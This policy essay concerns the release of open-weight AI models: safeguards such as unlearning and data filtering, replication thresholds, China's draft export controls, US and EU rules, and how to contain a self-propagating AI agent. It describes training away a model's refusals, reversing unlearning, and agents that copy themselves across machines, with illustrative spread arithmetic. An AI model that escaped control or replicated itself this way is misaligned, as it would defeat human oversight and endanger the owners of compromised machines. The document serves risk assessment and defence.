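After a model's weights are published, only the safeguards inside them remain. Developers mainly try to build these safeguards by training the finished model to resist tampering or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a safeguard almost as much work as training the model again, but so far it has fallen well short. Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. The methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone removing a model's refusals doesn't have to collect harmful examples, because the model can write them. Since outside teams have broken defences that looked strong in their makers' own tests, a release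 rule should count only defences that outsiders have tried and failed to break.

Filtering the training data works better than patching a model after training, because further training can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. In the studies Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far more strongly than patched models and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong material.

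Hacking looks harder to filter out than knowledge of biological threats. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the filtering, and it still beat its predecessor. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified these results. Such a small drop would make sense if hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer can remove papers about viruses without making the model worse at most jobs, but removing its ability to find bugs to attack would also make it worse at finding bugs to fix.

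Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much hacking ability an attacker could restore. Someone with enough computing power could have the model practise hacking, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If this brought the score back to 90% after a few days, the filtering would have achieved very little. A worst-case fine-tuning test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would show how much training an attacker needs. For the frontier rule, developers should compare the score after retraining with the scores of closed models.

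Filtering is therefore a good reason to lower a model's estimated risk in biology, but a weaker one in hacking. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method removes the risk completely. A newer idea is to train a model so that selected abilities are in separate parts, which the developer can keep private while publishing the rest. Researchers have shown this only in small models.

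These safeguards do little to prevent self-propagation. Moving a model's files and getting them to run is routine work for a system administrator, and a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model less useful. Someone could also get around filtered training data with a harness that supplies the missing attack details, as the Toronto harness did.

### Replication as a trigger

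Many large developers already have policies that could include a rule about replication. Zhang describes these policies, which became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as if-then commitments, in which a company must add specific safeguards if a model reaches a set level of ability in a dangerous field. At a lower level, the company might limit access to verified users, and at a higher one it might rule out public release. Nearly all the published policies have triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

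Replication seems to have become less prominent in developers' safety frameworks. Palisade says that Anthropic demoted it as a trigger and later dropped it, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category. The companies may describe these changes differently.

A closed developer has some grounds for such a change because it can cut off an escaped agent and guard its weights against theft, though these may not have been the companies' reasons. An open developer can do neither, so if it copied the closed companies' triggers, it would omit one that matters more for its own models.

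Tse and colleagues partly cover this. They let a developer suspend a release over loss of control but leave the exact limits to a companion framework. Their examples of worst-case testing concern biology and hacking. A replication rule could use both their red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and their yellow lines, which give early warning.

For the yellow line, the developer would train away the model's refusals, put it in the best public harness, and see whether it could break into one machine and install a working copy of itself. Several small Qwen models have already done this against easy targets. If the model crossed the line, the developer would run harder tests and restrict access until they were finished.

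To test whether a model crosses the red line for self-propagation, a developer would have copies of it find their own targets on an isolated network while a security team tried to remove them. The developer would withhold the weights if each copy made more than one new copy on average before it was removed. Nobody has run this test on an open model, so any first limit would be a guess. Developers should also run the test on small versions of their models, because more machines can run them.

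The result would depend on the harness as well as the model. Suppose an open model succeeds in 33% of its attempts with an ordinary programming tool, and each copy gets three attempts before somebody removes it. It produces 0.99 new copies on average, so the worm slowly dies out. If a new harness raised the success rate to 60%, each copy would produce 1.8 and the worm would spread, although the weights had not changed. (Apart from the 33%, these numbers are invented.)

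People who publish agent software could make the same comparison by testing their harness with the best small open models and measuring how much it adds to what an ordinary programming tool already makes possible. This rule would not restrict most programming assistants. A developer whose harness pushed growth above one could publish the parts that help defenders and let vetted researchers use the rest, much as the Toronto team plans to do.

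### Three cases

The table shows how the rules apply to a model that trails the frontier, a model that leads it, and a harness for an already public model.

| Case | Frontier rule | Risk zones | Replication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model six months behind the best closed one | Allows release | Green, yellow or red, depending on what retraining brings out | Withhold the weights if copies multiply in the test |
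| A model ahead of every closed one | Blocks release on Millidge's condition; the scrutiny scale requires the most intensive checks | Probably yellow or red if the lead includes a dangerous field | The same test, though a very large model has fewer machines to spread to |
| A harness that makes an existing open model self-propagating | Doesn't apply, because there is no new model | The existing model may turn red, but its weights are already public | Withhold the harness |

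On hacking, GLM-5.3 was close to the first case, and Epoch AI used it to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The frontier rule would have allowed its release without any check for this ability. The zones at least require the developer to check, although Z.AI and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

The rules mostly give the same answer for a model that leads in every field. They may differ for a model that leads only in an area like website code, because the zones would allow its release if it posed little danger in other fields. The zones are more sensible in this case, provided the developer has tested the model in those other fields after retraining.

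Rules that apply only to new models don't cover a new harness built for an older one, whose developer may have done everything right at release. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model when they change its training, tools or agent abilities, but that wouldn't cover a harness built by someone else. Open developers could close part of this gap by retesting their published models whenever a much better harness appears. If a model then crossed the red line, they could warn hosting sites and security teams, though they couldn't withdraw the weights.

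Only the person who wrote the harness could stop its release, and that person may be a student or hobbyist with no safety policy, no isolated network to test on and no idea that the code could spread on its own.

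## What governments could do at each threshold

Governments can bind developers who have no safety policy or would ignore one. China has drafted export controls that depend partly on where the frontier is. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a list of 40 technologies that companies could export only with a licence, or not at all. The list includes 23 AI technologies, and one entry covers models that are unusually large or rank among the best in the world. The commerce ministry had been consulting AI and chip companies about such controls since at least July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

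### Which models China's draft would cover

The entry on large models applies to their core technology, which includes the weights, the source code and the design. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three criteria:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations (the individual calculations a computer performs).
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
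- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

Sources differ on whether a model must meet one of the criteria or several to need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a limit on models that have two trillion parameters and were also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Akin, joins the three criteria with "or". *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, calls them alternatives and treats important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions. On the law firms' reading, a large enough model needs a licence whatever its training data.

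Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size criterion, and meeting one criterion is enough. It probably falls short on computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25. K3 would probably qualify on rank too, because the draft counts specialised abilities as well as overall performance, and K3 entered a ranking for website code in first place. The rule would have applied to K3 before its release, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover the weights Moonshot has published.

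The size criterion matters because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token, which keeps the cost of training down. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the total would be

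6 × (95 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25

or a fifth of the limit. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 5 × 10^26, five times the limit. A rule based only on computing power would therefore miss the largest Chinese models. A rule based on size has a different weakness, which ChinaTalk points out: developers choose the number of parameters, so they could stop just short of two trillion. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion, would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten for something.

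The ranking criterion is closest to Millidge's frontier condition but much broader. It covers any model in the top ten, and the measures include training efficiency and how often people use a model, neither of which makes it dangerous. The draft doesn't name a ranking, and rankings often differ. The same weights might need a licence in October but not in March, once ten better models exist. ChinaTalk groups this entry with controls that mainly protect intellectual property, which seems right, since a place in the top ten is better evidence of a model's commercial value than of its danger.

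Other entries address danger more directly. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code, changes it to escape detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI tools that reach set standards at finding software flaws. Both rules resemble a danger threshold below the frontier, because a tool could meet their criteria even if better ones existed elsewhere. None of the entries Akin lists mentions self-replication, but the malicious-code ban might cover some worms, and agents above certain standards of planning, tool use and cooperation would need a licence.

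### An exception for open releases

The licence would be close to a formality for a developer that publishes its weights. In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says open-source releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic approval, in most cases as soon as the company files. The table follows those answers and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading of them.

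| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use it through an API, a website or an app | No licence needed |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence needed |
| The company runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, with automatic approval available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs them | Licence needed |
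| The company publishes the weights for anyone | Licence needed, with automatic approval available |

This order is odd for a safety measure because a foreign cloud company that checked its customers and watched for abuse might have to wait for a full licence, while anyone could download the same weights after an automatic approval. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies and says it is unclear what the fast approval would mean in practice.

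Automatic approval applies only to restricted technology, so a company couldn't use it to publish a banned attack tool. But Akin reports that the exemption for technology already in the public domain applies to every AI entry, including those for banned technology. Once someone had published such a tool, the export controls would no longer cover it.

The only requirement in force is that, since 16 October, companies must register before exporting anything on the list. ChinaTalk thinks the government is collecting data to decide what to license. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Registration has not stopped these releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.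 Tencent published the weights of Hy4 on 20 November.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, though the law firm may have written it before the consultation ended. Separately, Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

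*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government has always been able to stop companies from publishing weights, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies foreign users, investors and staff, and put pressure on their American rivals' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissent would lead the government to restrict releases, because it already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A similar attack on Chinese infrastructure would probably do more to end open releases than a Chinese model topping a ranking.

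### The American and European positions

The US government has so far aimed its controls at closed models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for evidence of risk and be ready to act on it, instead of restricting them. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. Its advice is no longer current, and it predates every open model that comes close to the frontier in hacking.

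In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the AI Diffusion Framework, which required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese summary of the rule, notes that it did not cover open weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would achieve little. The department rescinded the rule that May. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

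American export law generally doesn't cover technology that anyone can already obtain, and China's draft has a similar exemption. In either country, a company might need permission to send a powerful model to one foreign customer, but not to post it on a public website where anyone, including that customer, can download it.

California's SB 53, which is already in force, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as China's draft. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't stop them from publishing weights. At the federal level, CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its release but had no power to delay it.

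The European Union's AI Act imposes the strictest duties now in force on open models. It excuses most open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the Chinese and Californian figure, and ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese models exceed it. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

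Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists models copying themselves among the risks to consider, so it covers Millidge's concern about escape more explicitly than China's draft does. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of these models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would remove only the copies that the developer and cooperative websites control. The Act also applies to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, though it is harder to enforce against a company with no office or income there.

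### Which tools still work after release

| Tool | Whom it binds | Effect once the weights have spread | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Developers within the country's reach | None on existing copies | Officials would decide what people may publish, without a reliable test of safety |
| Export control | Anyone sending the technology abroad | Almost none | Foreign users lose access, and an exemption for public releases defeats the purpose |
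| Ban on publishing or using a model | Developers, and users who obey the law | Businesses stop using it, criminals don't | Defenders lose a tool that attackers keep |
| Conditions on hosting sites | Sites that offer models for download | Casual downloads fall | People can share files elsewhere |
| Conditions on cloud companies | Companies that rent out computing power | Useful against very large models | Customers lose privacy and may move to laxer providers |

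Licensing suits the frontier condition best. Few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, so a government can identify them in advance. It could require a licence for models above a set size or level of computing power, and use a worst-case fine-tuning test to decide each application. Since no existing test can prove a model safe, the government could refuse a licence only when a model shows a specified dangerous ability after retraining, and otherwise grant it by a fixed deadline.

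Government review is poorly suited to the escape condition because anyone can write a harness, and no agency could review every update to every programming assistant. A narrower law might require people to withhold a harness and notify the government if their own tests show it spreading from machine to machine without help, but it wouldn't cover people who never ran such tests.

Export controls fit open weights poorly because publishing a file online releases it at home and abroad at once. To control exports effectively, a government would have to restrict domestic publication too. One advantage of export controls over ordinary licensing is that they can follow a company that moves. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had relocated to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the draft would bring such sales under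 export control even if the company had relocated.

Announcing a threshold in advance can also speed up the releases it is meant to prevent. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish models of more than two trillion parameters before the catalogue becomes final. A government that considered these models dangerous would need to pause their release during the consultation, whereas China chose only registration.

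Bans on using a foreign model would mostly affect the people least likely to misuse it, because a criminal gang would not delete its copy of GLM-5.2 as a bank would. Such a ban would also have taken away the model Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. A ban might still make sense for government networks if officials feared a hidden flaw in the model, but that is a different concern from misuse or escape.

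Once a large model has been released, rules for cloud companies are the most useful of these tools. Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, which would cost about $92,000 a month to rent at $2 an hour each, the top of Air and colleagues' range for a smaller model. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it from a company that could check their identity. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, which a determined person could buy. Identity checks therefore protect much better against misuse of the strongest open models than against small self-copying agents.

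The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but didn't finish the rule before the administration changed a year later. Similar checks by model-hosting sites would slow a model's spread in the first days after its release, until an approved user reposted the files.

### Free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish AI models would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. During the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much power to suppress it in advance. The court later withdrew the ruling to reconsider the case,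 and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding precedent. But opponents of licensing AI models could make a similar argument.

Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The order was lawful because it concerned what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government could defend a rule on dangerous models in the same way, by tying it to a specific ability such as breaking into computers.

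Model weights probably have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than an agent's harness, because no person writes weights or can read them as text, while a harness is ordinary source code that programmers write and discuss. The US government might therefore find it easier to stop a company from publishing a frontier model than a student from publishing a self-propagating agent. A law against either would stand a better chance in court if it covered few models or programs, required officials to decide quickly, and let developers appeal to a judge.

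### Foreign releases and sovereignty

A common objection to any national rule is that developers elsewhere would keep publishing. This is a strong objection to an American licence in 2026, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Even if the US government blocked every large American release, the best open models would be almost as capable. The Chinese government's decisions matter more at present, and a limit that both countries enforced would matter most.

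Such a limit would not need every government's agreement at first, because very few companies outside the two countries could train a model of this kind. It would become less effective as training became cheaper, so its main benefit would be more time to build defences.

Other countries might object to two powers deciding which models they can have. Shivam describes Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen and now face uncertainty about future versions. Anthropic's foreign customers had a similar experience in June 2026, when an American order cut off their access to the company's best models. Open weights can't be recalled once they are released. This is why a dangerous release is so serious, but it also means that a business or a hospital in Delhi running its own copy of an open model wouldn't lose it in a political dispute between Washington and Beijing.

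This gives many governments a good reason to want open models, though not necessarily every open model. Most businesses don't need one that can break into a company network. For the few organisations that do, such as national security teams, the developer's government could allow a copy to run on guarded machines in their own countries. The arrangement would work only if the recipient trusted the supplier to maintain it. China's commerce ministry promises easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so access would depend on diplomatic relations even where China eased its export rules.

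### When an agent is already spreading

None of these rules would stop an agent that had already escaped with an open model. Defenders would have to ensure that each copy made fewer than one new copy on average. The table uses Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate in Palisade's experiment and starts with 1,000 copies. The other figures are invented, and no agent has faced these defences in a published test.

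| Response | Chance that an attempt works | Attempts before removal | New copies per copy | Copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 4 | 1.32 | about 16,000 |
| Patches close a third of the openings | 22% | 4 | 0.88 | about 280 |
| Owners remove each copy sooner | 33% | 3 | 0.99 | about 900 |
| Both | 22% | 3 | 0.66 | about 16 |

Modest improvements can therefore be enough, especially in combination, but they would have to cover the machines the agent can reach, not just the best-defended ones.

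*Faster patching.* A 2021 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA orders civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to use, often within two weeks. It doesn't apply to hospitals, schools or private companies. Two weeks may be too long, since an AI model can turn a published fix into a working attack before most people install the fix. Many cheap devices never get a fix at all. Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected devices to say how long they will provide security updates, but it doesn't set a minimum length. Requiring several years of automatic updates would take effect slowly, so a government would have to impose this requirement long before an emergency.

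An agent that runs its own model on stolen computers has to use a lot of computing power. Cloud companies could look for unexpected AI models much as they already look for criminals who use hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Owners may find this harder on machines that normally run AI models. Hosting sites could also help, because some of Palisade's agents downloaded their weights from Hugging Face. If a site knew which model a worm used, it could pause downloads of that model for a few days and warn the owners of machines that had recently downloaded it. The pause would not affect agents that carried the files with them.

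Identity checks matter if the agent rents machines instead of stealing them. A provider that requires a verified person or company behind each account can close all the accounts linked to a false identity. But an agent needs only one provider that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check identities, and Conway Cloud, which hosts Automaton, advertises to agents that pay for themselves. Governments could require such providers to name a human responsible for each agent and to shut the agent down on request. Such rules would not affect an agent running entirely on hijacked machines.

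*Takedown.* Police have removed malicious software from other people's computers before. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, and later used them to send an update that deleted the program. Emotet was back by November. The operation depended on Emotet's central command servers. A worm whose copies each have their own model would have no such servers, though police could start with the few GPU machines that the Toronto worm relies on.

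In April 2021, the FBI tried a different method. With a court's permission, it removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first, but it didn't fix the flaws that had let the hackers in. If police deleted 90% of a worm's copies at once and changed nothing else, the worm would recover its former numbers in between eight and nine generations, at 1.32 new copies per copy. That would gain defenders little more than a day if a generation takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes, the time for four attempts at the pace of Palisade's agent. Police would need to patch each machine as they cleaned it, or at least disconnect it until the owner could patch it.

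Governments would also have to act in many countries at about the same time. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests, such as preserving evidence. Palisade's chain of copies ran in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The first three belong to the convention, but India has long stayed outside it, as has China. KSL reports that the United States and China made progress in 2026 on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. That system could carry an early warning, along with the digital fingerprints of the worm's files and the addresses of infected machines. Each country would still need people with the legal power to clean those machines within hours, and neither government has said who they would be.
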